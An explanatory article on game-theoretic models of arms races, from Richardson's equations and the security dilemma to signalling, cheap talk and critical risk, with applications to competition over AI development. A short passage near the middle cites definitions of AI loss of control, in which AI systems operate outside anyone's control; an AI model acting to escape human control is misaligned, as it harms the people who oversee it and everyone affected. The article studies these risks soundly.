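# Game-Theoretic Models of Arms Races and Contests That Rivals Cannot Afford to Lose

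## What an arms race model contains, and what "cannot afford to lose" means

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons or other means of power, each because of what the other has or may soon have. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons after 1945. Mathematical models of such races date from the years after the First World War. Most models in use today come from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. Since 2013, researchers have applied these models to companies and states that compete to develop artificial intelligence. Much of this work focuses on when losing looks so bad to an actor that it accepts a high risk of disaster rather than back down.

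### Two rivals and four outcomes

In game theory, a game has players, strategies each player can choose from, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much a player values each outcome. Suppose two rival states are deciding whether to build a new weapon. Each must choose restraint (holding back) or racing (building as fast as possible) without knowing what the other has chosen, so there are four possible outcomes. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the state whose choices are on the left, and the second is the payoff to its rival.

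| | Rival chooses restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Racing** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 4 and restraint yields 3. If the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. Racing is the best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. The rival has the same payoffs, so both race and both get 1. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium because neither state can gain by changing only its own choice, which would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. Both states would prefer mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because either state could get 4 by racing while the other holds back.

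This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who each do better by confessing. As the encyclopedia points out, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should race. Better intelligence about the rival's intentions would therefore not change its choice in a single play of this game.

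If the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, restraint becomes the best response to restraint (3 against 2), while racing remains the best response to racing (1 against 0). A state might value a lead this little because it cannot turn extra weapons into territory or influence. The game now has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but each may race if it doubts that the other will hold back. This is the trust dilemma, or stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but go hungry if a companion runs off after a rabbit. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) used both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to examine what makes restraint between states more likely.

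In the third game, racing while the rival holds back is again worth 4, and mutual racing is worth -5, as if two crash programmes were likely to end in war. A state that expects its rival to race does better to hold back (0 rather than -5), and a state that expects its rival to hold back does better to race (4 rather than 3). In each of the two equilibria where the players do not choose at random, one side races and the other holds back. This game is Chicken, and the advantage goes to whichever state convinces the other that it will not give way.

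| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Mutual restraint | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mutual racing | 1 | 1 | -5 |
| Restraint alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns have the same rivals, weapon and available choices, and each could fairly be called an arms race. Changing one payoff turns the first game into either of the others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to Chicken, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Labels like these are reasonable starting points, but an analyst still has to check the payoffs.

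A single round of the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is easy to mislabel as a prisoner's dilemma. An unsafe player earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe player earns 1 and 0.6 respectively. Unsafe development is therefore dominant, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but both players also earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. Game theorists call this order of payoffs Deadlock, and it gives the players no reason to regret racing. The dilemma appears only over the whole game, in which unsafe players run a growing risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of surviving, so mutual unsafety is worse once the risk exceeds about 13%.

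### The stake

The stake is the value of winning minus the value of losing. In the tables, winning means racing while the rival shows restraint, and losing means the reverse, so the stake is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, and 2 in the trust dilemma. The stake grows when winning becomes more valuable or losing becomes worse.

Equal increases in the stake can have different effects. In the Chicken column, raising the value of winning from 4 to 10 adds 6 to the stake but does not change the order of the outcomes, so a state that expects its rival to race still prefers to yield. Lowering the value of losing from 0 to -6 also adds 6 to the stake, but it makes yielding worse than the shared disaster at -5. Racing is then dominant again and the game is once more a prisoner's dilemma, although the value of the disaster has not changed.

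An actor that literally "cannot afford to lose" considers defeat worse than the disaster. Few governments need to rank the outcomes this way. An actor may consider the disaster the worst outcome and still accept some chance of it to avoid defeat. The critical risk is the highest probability of disaster that the actor will accept rather than concede.

### Why defeat may look unaffordable

The loss from defeat may simply be very large. A state that falls behind may fear conquest or subjugation, and Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited while holding back drives rivalry between states most strongly. At worst, an exploited state loses its sovereignty. He expected this loss to matter less where the two states share a culture or have compatible ideologies, or where the losing side's citizens expect to gain economically. Returning to the stag hunt, he argued that a hunter who will starve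 if he does not eat today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions.

In the trust dilemma above, with a payoff of 0 for holding back while its rival arms, a state does best to hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If that payoff falls to -10, the state needs to be about 92% sure. It still values mutual restraint as much as before, but wrongly trusting its rival would now hurt it more.

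A moderate but permanent loss can outweigh a severe one from which the loser recovers. Suppose a state loses 1 unit of value for each year it is behind, and gives each year 95% of the weight of the year before. Being behind for five years is then a loss of about 4.5 units, and being behind forever is a loss of 20. Jervis wrote that states that can recover have a margin of time and error. They can respond after seeing what a rival does, so they need not race at the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions because it was an island, but Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long.

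American officials argued over this when they considered a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters, in a line Jervis quotes, held that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

A loss can be both large and permanent when a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain such an advantage through powerful AI and a second state that fears losing its sovereignty as a result. The second state's fate would then depend on how the first chose to behave, and it would have no later chance to correct a mistake. It may therefore prefer to start a conflict beforehand, which gives the leading state a reason to prove in advance that it would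 hold back.

A president or chief executive who backs down may also lose office or reputation, even if the country or company would recover quickly. Bertrand Russell, writing about nuclear brinkmanship, predicted that statesmen would eventually dread loss of face more than annihilation. In the Chicken column, a country that yields forgoes a gain but loses nothing else. If its leader would also lose his post, and he rates that loss at 6 on the same scale, his own payoff for yielding is -6. He then faces a prisoner's dilemma even though his country is in a game of Chicken. Most models leave this out because their players are whole states. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, for example, take a state's self-interest to consist mainly of survival, prosperity and its position in the international system. That is a sensible simplification, though it may understate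 how reluctant governments are to concede.

The distinction matters in practice because a measure that relieves one of these fears may do nothing for another. Jervis recalled that in the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable rival has less to fear from holding back. But hardening missile silos would not reassure a leader who is worried about the next election.

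### Believed payoffs

All these payoffs are the ones decision makers perceive. As Jervis put it, they act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual situation. In the 1920s and 1930s, France felt more threatened by Germany than Britain did, and the two governments adopted different policies towards it. A false belief about defeat has the same effect on the choice as a true one. Two states that would both be content with mutual restraint will still race if each believes the other would race regardless, and each can then cite the other's programme as proof that it was right.

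Sometimes an analysis leaves out a possible outcome. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered building a railway towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. It compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, an omission he thought strongly biased the analysis.

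Claims about how bad defeat would be also come from people with a stake in the answer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms race narrative is a powerful political tool as well as a description, and that in the United States the story of an AI race with China is a central argument against domestic regulation. Senator Ted Cruz made this argument when he announced a Senate hearing on the subject in 2025. The fear may still be sincere and correct, but a modeller cannot infer a government's payoffs directly from its speeches.

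### Rivalry without an end, and races with a finish line

The word "race" covers two kinds of contest. Most military rivalries are open-ended. Britain and Germany could each start another battleship the next year, so neither could ever finish, and either could be behind by a little or a lot. Other contests have a finish line and one winner, as when two firms work on the same invention and only the first to file gets the patent. A competitor one day late may get nothing, so putting money or care into anything but speed looks risky near the end.

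Roussel and colleagues express the difference with W, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (coming first brings no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). They set the value of winning safely at 1. The loser of a safe race then gets 1 - W, so W is the stake.

Some people expect AI development to have a finish line of this sort. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work. Superintelligence (ASI) goes further. Roussel and colleagues define it as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, though they note that no definition has general agreement. The case for a finish line is that such a system could take over the work of improving AI, so a lead of a few months might widen until nobody could catch up. The leader might then convert that lead into military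 dominance. For this reason, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that at most one party could win. Others doubt that the first to arrive would gain a decisive advantage, and nobody knows for certain that superintelligence is possible, but believing in a finish line can be enough to make competitors hurry.

An AI race may also end with no winner, because the developers lose control of what they have built. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that much of the literature never explains what control is, and argues that people could lose it through sufficient disruption without any AI system gaining it.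 Most race models treat loss of control more narrowly, as a catastrophe that harms winner and loser alike, whoever caused it. Roussel and colleagues allow the harm to exceed the value of winning.

### What the models can and cannot do

A model of this kind shows what follows from its assumptions. It can reveal a bad inference, such as concluding that both sides will choose restraint because both would be better off with it. It can also show where a conclusion changes, as with the fall in payoff from 0 to -6 in the Chicken example. When a game has more than one equilibrium, the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players will reach.

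The mathematics also can't supply the payoffs, so the modeler has to assume them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a reading that other researchers dispute, and gives each country a security payoff equal to its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This payoff has no term for a disaster that harms both countries, so a country that slows down for safety can only lose. The derivation is sound, but its conclusion follows mostly from the choice of payoff.

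Before the AI debate, *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) raised a more general objection, that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. It argued that theorists should work on better models of how agreements hold when no authority can enforce them. In both games, two players who cannot talk each choose once, which certainly leaves out much of diplomacy. A richer model would still need a number for how bad each government thinks defeat would be, and that number has to come from history, experiments or the people who make the decision.

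## Mutual arming, repeated play and distrust, 1919 to 2004

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker known in his lifetime mainly for his work on weather prediction, developed the first mathematical model of arms races to gain wide use. He began to write the causes of war as systems of equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. According to Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, Richardson's first major publication on conflict appeared in 1919, but his two main books on the subject found a publisher only in 1960, seven years after he died.

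Let x and y be the armaments of two rival states. Richardson's equations give the speed at which each grows:

dx/dt = ky - ax + g

dy/dt = lx - by + h

The first term, ky, is the first state's reaction to its rival's arms, with k measuring the strength of that reaction. The second, -ax, is the fatigue and expense of keeping up its own arms, which slow its buildup more as its arsenal grows. The last, g, is its grievance against the rival, which stays the same however many weapons either side has. A contented state has a negative g. In the second equation, l, b and h play the same roles for the rival.

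If both states scrapped all their weapons but kept their grievances, x and y would fall to zero but immediately start growing again at the rates g and h. Richardson concluded that mutual disarmament would not last unless the grievances were resolved. Disarmament by one side alone would not last either, because the armed neighbour would provoke the disarmed state to rearm.

The two states stop arming when both growth rates are zero, which happens at

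x = (bg + kh)/(ab - kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab - kl).

The two sides approach this balance only if their distances from it, X and Y, shrink over time. The grievances cancel in the equations for these distances, which leaves dX/dt = kY - aX and dY/dt = lX - bY. Solutions grow or shrink like e^(λt), where λ satisfies λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab - kl) = 0. This equation has two real roots, which add up to -(a + b) and multiply to ab - kl. If ab > kl, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction, both roots are negative and the distances shrink toward zero, so the race is stable. If ab < kl, one root is positive and the distances grow without limit.

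Tracing the responses to one extra weapon gives the same result. The rival eventually answers it with l/b weapons, and the first state answers those with k/a times as many. Each round multiplies the increase by kl/(ab), so the responses die out if this number is below 1.

Suppose that k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 10, with time in years. Both states' arms settle at 10 units. If they start with nothing, each has 6.3 units after one year and 9.5 after three. If k and l are 3 instead and nothing else changes, each state has 17 units after one year, 191 after three and 1,474 after five, and only war, bankruptcy or a change of policy will stop the growth.

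Contented states can also race. If both grievances in the runaway case are -10 instead of 10, the balance point is 10 units each. Two states that start with 9 units each disarm completely in a little over two years, while two that start with 11 each race without limit. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes on the equations, connects this case with Richardson's suspicion that much of what people condemn as aggression (a large g) is really defensiveness (a large k).

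Richardson also tried a version in which each state reacts to the gap between the rival's arms and its own, and this version always reaches a stable level. With a reaction of 3, fatigue of 2 and a grievance of 10, both states stop at 5 units, although the same numbers produced a runaway race when the states reacted to the rival's total. He did not doubt that such rivalry existed, but he did not think it could be the whole explanation, because arms races do occur.

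### The fit to spending before 1914

To test his equations, Richardson treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, and assumed that the two sides had equal reactions and equal fatigue. Adding the equations then shows that the yearly rise in combined military spending should be (k - a) times the amount by which that spending exceeds a fixed level. Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, had by then redefined x as threats minus co-operation, so the fixed level is roughly the military spending that trade and other friendly contact could offset.

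The four points given by the budgets in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* lie close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 that starts from £195 million.

| Period | Average combined budget, £m | Actual rise, £m | Rise on the fitted line, £m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1910–11 | 209.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| 1912–13 | 263.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

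A positive slope means that k is larger than a, the unstable case. The four powers spent £199 million in 1909, just above the level at which their spending would have held steady, and the excess then more than doubled every year. Richardson wrote that he had been "incredulous about the marvelously good fit", in a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016).

He was right to be wary, because four points are few for a line with two adjustable numbers, and the combined total doesn't show who was reacting to whom. Between 1909 and 1912 France and Russia raised their budgets by almost £30 million while Germany and Austria-Hungary raised theirs by less than £10 million. Germany alone then accounted for more than half of the total rise in 1912–13. Germany might have been reacting late, but the equations include no delay. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms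 Race Model*, adds that spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, such as pressure from an arms industry, or because both sides respond to a third country. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas thought that weapons programmes mostly followed such domestic pressures and that action and reaction explained little.

Later attempts to estimate the equations have not settled the matter. Researchers have to choose what to count as arms, which exchange rate to use and how long a state takes to respond. When the equations fit poorly, it is hard to tell whether the model or one of these choices is at fault. Researchers can also keep changing the choices until they get a good fit. According to Smith, most surveys find limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. The equations seemed to fit India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken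 down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

Adding a third state can also make a stable system unstable. If each state reacts to each rival with strength 1.5 and has fatigue of 2, any two of them will settle at stable levels of arms. All three together will arm without limit, because each reacts to its two rivals with a combined strength of 3, which exceeds its fatigue.

A deeper objection is that nobody in the model makes choices. Richardson knew this, and wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Scott Gates and colleagues (2016), whom Smith quotes, pointed out that the model contains no decision to use force. It also omits what is at stake. A government that dreads defeat presumably has a larger k than one that could tolerate it, but the equations do not show what determines k or what would persuade the government to lower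 it.

### The threat of future racing

Players in the prisoner's dilemma compare outcomes, and if they play only once, both race. But most arms races last for years. A government that builds extra battleships this year has to expect its rival to respond in next year's naval budget, and that expectation may be enough to hold it back.

Suppose the same two states play round after round. In each round, a state's payoff is T if it races alone, R if both hold back and P if both race. Each state gives the next round a weight w, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. Each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round.

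A state that keeps to restraint gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 - w). A state that breaks the arrangement gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + wP/(1 - w). Restraint is at least as good when

R/(1 - w) ≥ T + wP/(1 - w).

Multiplying through by 1 - w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T - R)/(T - P).

The numerator is the gain from racing first, and the denominator is how much the state's payoff drops once the rival responds. The threat is believable because racing is a state's best response to a rival that races.

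With payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing, states must give the next round a weight of only 1/3 to sustain restraint. If the payoff for racing alone rises to 10, the required weight rises to 7/9. A larger prize makes restraint harder to sustain even when both states are patient and each can see what the other does. Raising the payoff for mutual racing from 1 to 2.5, with racing alone back at 4, doubles the original required weight to 2/3, because the threat of mutual racing deters little when it is nearly as good as mutual restraint.

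The weight a state gives the next round also depends on how quickly cheating can be detected, because a round in effect lasts until the rival responds. Suppose that each year counts for 95% of the one before. If racing alone is worth 4, restraint survives even if a secret programme could stay hidden for 21 years. If racing alone is worth 10, restraint survives only if the rival would find out and respond within about five years, so inspectors and satellites matter more as the payoff from racing alone grows.

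All of this assumes that there will be a next round in which to respond. Suppose instead that a state that races alone for one round might gain a decisive advantage, after which it gets 4 in every later round and the loser cannot respond. If the chance of this is one half, the cheat can expect an average of 2.5 per later round instead of 1, and the required weight rises from 1/3 to 2/3. If the chance is above two thirds, the cheat's expected future is better than mutual restraint, and no weight is high enough. Patience then works against restraint, since a patient state cares more about the years of dominance that follow. An approach that may work for battleships could therefore fail for a technology that people believe will settle the contest.

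Even without a finish line, restraint is only one possible equilibrium. Constant racing is another, because each state's best response to a rival that always races is to race too. If states respond to one violation by racing forever, a false intelligence report of a violation would end restraint permanently. Milder punishments can let restraint survive a mistake, but they deter less. Much therefore depends on what a state can infer from the weapons it sees its rival build.

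### The security dilemma

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for a situation in which a state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states arm in response, and everyone may end up worse off even though nobody wanted to attack. Jervis asked when the problem would be severe and when a state could protect itself without frightening its neighbours.

His answer had two parts. The first is the offence-defence balance, or whether it is easier to take territory than to hold it. Where attack has the advantage, a state that waits may lose a great deal, so even a peaceful government feels pressure to move early. The second is whether a state can tell its rival's offensive weapons from defensive ones. Fixed fortifications do not threaten neighbours, but an army that can defend a border can often cross it too. Combining the two factors gives four situations.

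| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | The dilemma is at its worst; Jervis called this world "doubly dangerous" | The dilemma remains, but a state can often become safer without endangering others |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | Peaceful states can identify one another, though aggression may still pay | There is little or no dilemma; the world is "doubly safe" |

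Before 1914, strategists on the continent expected the side that attacked first to gain a major advantage. The war proved them wrong, but their governments had already acted on the belief.

Critics doubt that the scheme is usable, since most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. Baliga and Sjöström, in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), also treat the distinction as weak in practice. Charles Glaser, who defends the theory, replies that one should compare both sides having a weapon with neither having it, rather than consider what the weapon can do on its own. That is a better test, but governments would still have to predict the result, which the generals of 1914 did badly.

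### How much trust restraint requires

The trust dilemma makes the cost of a wrong guess precise. Let S be the payoff for holding back while the rival races, and let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint then yields pR + (1 - p)S on average, and racing yields pT + (1 - p)P. Restraint is at least as good when p(R - T) ≥ (1 - p)(P - S), or

p ≥ (P - S)/((R - T) + (P - S)).

A state loses P - S by trusting a rival that races, and R - T by racing against a rival that would have held back. With R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the state loses 1 from either mistake, so it holds back only if it is at least 50% sure that its rival will too. If S falls to -8, the state loses 9 from misplaced trust and needs to be 90% sure, so a government that thinks its rival is 80% likely to hold back will race.

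The formula also shows that where defeat is the main fear, protecting the state that holds back lowers the required trust more than taking away the gains of the state that races. When S = -8 and T = 2, the required trust is 90%. Making racing alone less useful, so that T falls to 0, lowers it to 75%. If T stays at 2 and better defences bring S back up to 0 instead, it falls to 50%.

Being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones instead changes p. Suppose the government with 80% trust sees its rival build only fortifications. A peaceful rival would certainly do this, and an aggressive one would do it perhaps one time in four to look harmless. The government should then raise its trust to about 94%, which is enough for restraint even at S = -8. If every weapon could be used to attack, the same construction would leave the government's trust at 80%.

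But p depends on the rival's expectations, because the rival is making the same calculation and will decide whether to hold back based on how likely it thinks this state is to do so. If two rational governments are certain that they are in a trust dilemma, and each knows that the other knows, it is hard to see why they would not choose restraint. Jervis thought that spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. Later theorists asked whether leaders who understood spirals perfectly could still be caught in them.

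### Greedy states and security seekers

Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) assumes that states are unsure about each other's motives. As Baliga and Sjöström describe the model, greedy states want war, security seekers want peace, and a state cannot tell at first which kind it faces. Even a rational state that understands the spiral therefore has a reason to arm, because its rival may be greedy.

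If every state is either a security seeker or greedy, a little doubt about rivals need not cause an arms race. Suppose security seekers will hold back from arming only if they are at least 90% sure that a rival is also a security seeker. They can then all hold back as long as no more than 10% of possible rivals are greedy. If they need to be only 50% sure, up to half of possible rivals can be greedy.

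Kydd's states also meet over several periods, so the amount a state arms at first can signal whether it is greedy or a security seeker. The signal has to lower the sender's payoff, and lower it more for a greedy state than for a security seeker, or greedy states would copy it. Suppose that mutual racing is worth 1 to every state and that scrapping its long-range bombers directly lowers any state's payoff by 1. A security seeker that scraps them wins its rival's trust and reaches mutual restraint, which is worth 3 to it, so it ends with 2. A greedy state cares little for the status quo and can't attack without the bombers, so a trusting rival might be worth only 1.5 to it. Scrapping them would leave it with 0.5, less than the 1 it gets from racing, so it keeps them. The rival can therefore learn from the scrapping, but not from a speech, that the state is a security seeker.

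### How a small doubt can make an arms race certain

Baliga and Sjöström reached a much bleaker result by letting states differ by degrees. They took the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 imagined a householder and a burglar meeting at night, both with guns. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other might, or because he thinks the other thinks he might.

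In their model, two states simultaneously decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that builds bears a cost c, and also gains a small advantage m if its rival does not build. A state that does not build while its rival does loses d, which is larger than any possible c. Each state knows its own c but only the range of possible values for its rival's. The cost can be political or moral as well as financial, so some leaders may find arming painful while others enjoy it.

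A state with a cost below m builds regardless of what its rival does. Every other state prefers mutual restraint, but would build if it were sure its rival would. If a state thinks its rival will build with probability q, it does better to build when its cost is below (1 - q)m + qd.

If d = 10, m = 0.4 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, then 5% of states have a cost below 0.4 and always build. The other 95% would prefer that nobody built.

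1. Every state knows that its rival builds with a probability of at least 5%. At that probability, building is the better choice for any state with a cost below 0.88, which is 11% of states.
2. Every state can work this out, so it now expects its rival to build with a probability of at least 11%. That brings in every state with a cost below about 1.46, or 18%.
3. The same argument raises the share to 27%, then 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, and at the next step it includes everyone.

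The only equilibrium is an arms race in which both states arm with certainty. When two states with costs of 7 meet, each pays 7 for a weapon that neither wants, even though neither has made an error. An arms race remains the only equilibrium however small the share of states that always build, as long as it is not zero, although a smaller share adds steps to the argument.

The result depends on how costs are distributed. Suppose that 5% of states have costs below 0.4, but almost all the others have costs between 4 and 8. A state with a cost of 4 would build only if it thought its rival more than 37.5% likely to do so. It expects only 5%, so it does not build, and distrust spreads no further. The general requirement for distrust to spread, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, is that for every cost c, the share of states with costs below c, multiplied by d, must be at least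 c. A larger d, meaning a greater fear of falling behind, makes this easier to satisfy, so distrust can spread through populations of states where it would otherwise have stopped.

The model applies only if states are quite unsure of each other's payoffs. If each knows the other's cost to within a narrow range, the condition fails and restraint becomes possible again. Restraint can also become possible if only one state is open, since the chain cannot form when that state's preferences are common knowledge and it is not among the few that always build. Real governments know a good deal about each other, though perhaps least about how much a rival's leader would like to be ahead, which is what matters in the model.

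### Why talk can help

Talk ought to be useless in this game. Every state, whatever its plans, wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to claim that it is peaceful. If nobody can enforce a promise, a state can break it without penalty. Baliga and Sjöström also proved that the obvious arrangement, in which states with low costs announce themselves as hawks and the rest as doves, makes an arms race certain.

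They found another that works. States fall into three groups by their cost of arming. Very tough states have the lowest costs and include every state that always builds. Fairly tough states come next, and normal states have the highest costs. Very tough and normal states say "Dove", and fairly tough states say "Hawk".

| | Rival is very tough (says Dove) | Rival is fairly tough (says Hawk) | Rival is normal (says Dove) |
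|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough (says Dove)** | Both arm | Both arm | Only the very tough state arms |
| **Fairly tough (says Hawk)** | Both arm | Neither arms | Both arm |
| **Normal (says Dove)** | Only the rival arms | Both arm | Neither arms |

No group gains by changing its message. A very tough state intends to arm anyway and wants an unarmed rival, which it is most likely to get by saying "Dove". A normal state would end up in more arms races if it said "Hawk". A fairly tough state cares most about matching its rival, because arming costs it little enough that being caught unarmed would hurt it much more than building weapons would. Saying "Hawk" guarantees a match, because two states that both say "Hawk" hold back, and if only one says it, both arm.

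When both states say "Dove", each learns that the other is not one of the fairly tough states, whose costs lie just below those of normal states. Ruling these out leaves a gap in the possible costs, like the one between 0.4 and 4 in the earlier example. The chain of suspicion stops at this gap, so normal states can trust each other.

Baliga and Sjöström showed that the probability of an arms race falls almost to zero when states that always build are rare enough, but they have to be very rare. With the evenly spread costs above and 5% of states always building, their equations give mutual restraint in only about 44% of encounters. In another 24%, a very tough state arms against a normal one that believed it. Mutual restraint rises to 73% if the share of states that always build is 0.5%, and to 90% if it is 0.05%. All three results are much better than a certain arms race, and every kind of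 state expects to do better with talk than without it. But the model also has equilibria in which both sides ignore whatever the other says, and it doesn't guarantee that states will choose the useful one.

Baliga and Sjöström match their three groups to historical cases. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a pause in British and German battleship building, which they read as a sincere offer from a dove. Germany responded as a hawk, and the race went on. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's, with no intention of keeping it. The nuclear test ban of 1963 may have been a case of two sincere doves. These examples illustrate the categories but do not test the model, because anyone who sorts governments into types after seeing what they did can make most histories fit.

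The model also assumes that a rival is very probably in a trust dilemma. If both sides are known to prefer racing whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma played once, talk achieves nothing. Baliga and Sjöström expect the prisoner's dilemma to be the more likely of the two when the perceived advantage of striking first is large, so diplomacy would be least effective then.

Distrust does not always produce a spiral. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) analysed a bargaining game in which one side's aggression makes the other more aggressive only if losses from conflict are small and the first-mover advantage is large. Otherwise, a state that expects its rival to be aggressive becomes more inclined to back down, as in Chicken.

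## When conceding costs more than the risk of disaster, 1959 to 1994

### Critical risk

In Chicken, whether a state should stand firm or concede depends on what its rival will do. Governments in a crisis usually do not know this, so they have to decide how much risk of disaster to accept.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, took up this question in public lectures in Boston in March 1959. His first example was a bank robbery, which Casselman retells in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. In December 1958 a grey-haired woman passed a New York bank teller a note claiming that the glass in front of her held acid and threatening to throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with money. He gave her $3,420.

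Casselman puts the damage to the teller at 0 if he refuses and she does nothing, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he refuses and she throws the acid. His expected damage from refusing is therefore 100 times the probability that she would throw it, so he should comply if that probability is above 1/5. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing applied the idea to international crises in their 1977 book *Conflict Among Nations*. Let W be the value of winning, L the value of conceding and D the value of disaster, which happens if both sides stand firm. If the rival stands firm with probability q, standing firm is at least as good as conceding when

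(1 - q)W + qD ≥ L, or q ≤ (W - L)/(W - D).

The right-hand side is the critical risk, which is the stake divided by the gap between winning and disaster. With W = 10 and D = -100, it varies with the value of conceding as follows:

| Value of conceding (L) | Critical risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| -50 | 55% |
| -90 | 91% |
| -100 | 100% |

When conceding is as bad as disaster, no risk of disaster is too high, and the actor loses nothing by standing firm even if it is sure its rival will too. This is the formal meaning of a contest that an actor cannot afford to lose. When the payoff for conceding is -90, the actor still considers disaster the worst outcome but will accept a ten-in-eleven chance of it.

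Fear of defeat raises the critical risk more than an equally large prize does. Lowering L from 0 to -90 adds 90 to the stake and brings the critical risk to 91%. Raising W from 10 to 100 adds the same amount but brings the critical risk only to 50%. W would have to be 1,000 to bring it to 91%, and no finite prize could bring it to 100% while conceding remained better than disaster. A worse disaster lowers the critical risk. If D is -200, the critical risk at L = -90 falls to 48%. Researchers have since asked whether fear of a shared AI catastrophe would restrain developers in the same way.

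The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had used a similar limit in 1930 to predict who gives way in bargaining. Suppose a union and an employer have 12 to divide. The union demands 10, the employer offers it 6, and a strike would leave both with nothing. Since the union can take 6 for certain, it will risk up to a 40% chance of a strike to get 10. The employer would keep 6 under its own offer and 2 under the union's demand, so it will risk up to a 67% chance. Under Zeuthen's rule, the union concedes next because its limit is lower. Unlike a state in Chicken, which must either yield or hold firm, the union can concede a little at a time.

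The payoffs in these formulas must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent the gambles a person would accept. Rating concession at -90 on this scale already means that the government would take a 91% chance of disaster to avoid conceding. The formula therefore can't show how much risk a government will tolerate unless somebody has measured its preferences in another way. It is more useful for working out which changes would raise or lower that tolerance.

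*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) applies the critical risk to surprise nuclear attack. Each side can wait or strike, and waiting is risky because the other side may strike first. Suppose peace is worth 0, striking first -20 and being struck first -100. A government will then wait only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 20%, which is its critical risk. If its rival moves missiles onto submarines that would survive a first strike and retaliate, striking first might be worth -90, and the government will wait unless it is at least 90% sure of an attack. A high critical risk helps keep the peace here because waiting is the risky choice.

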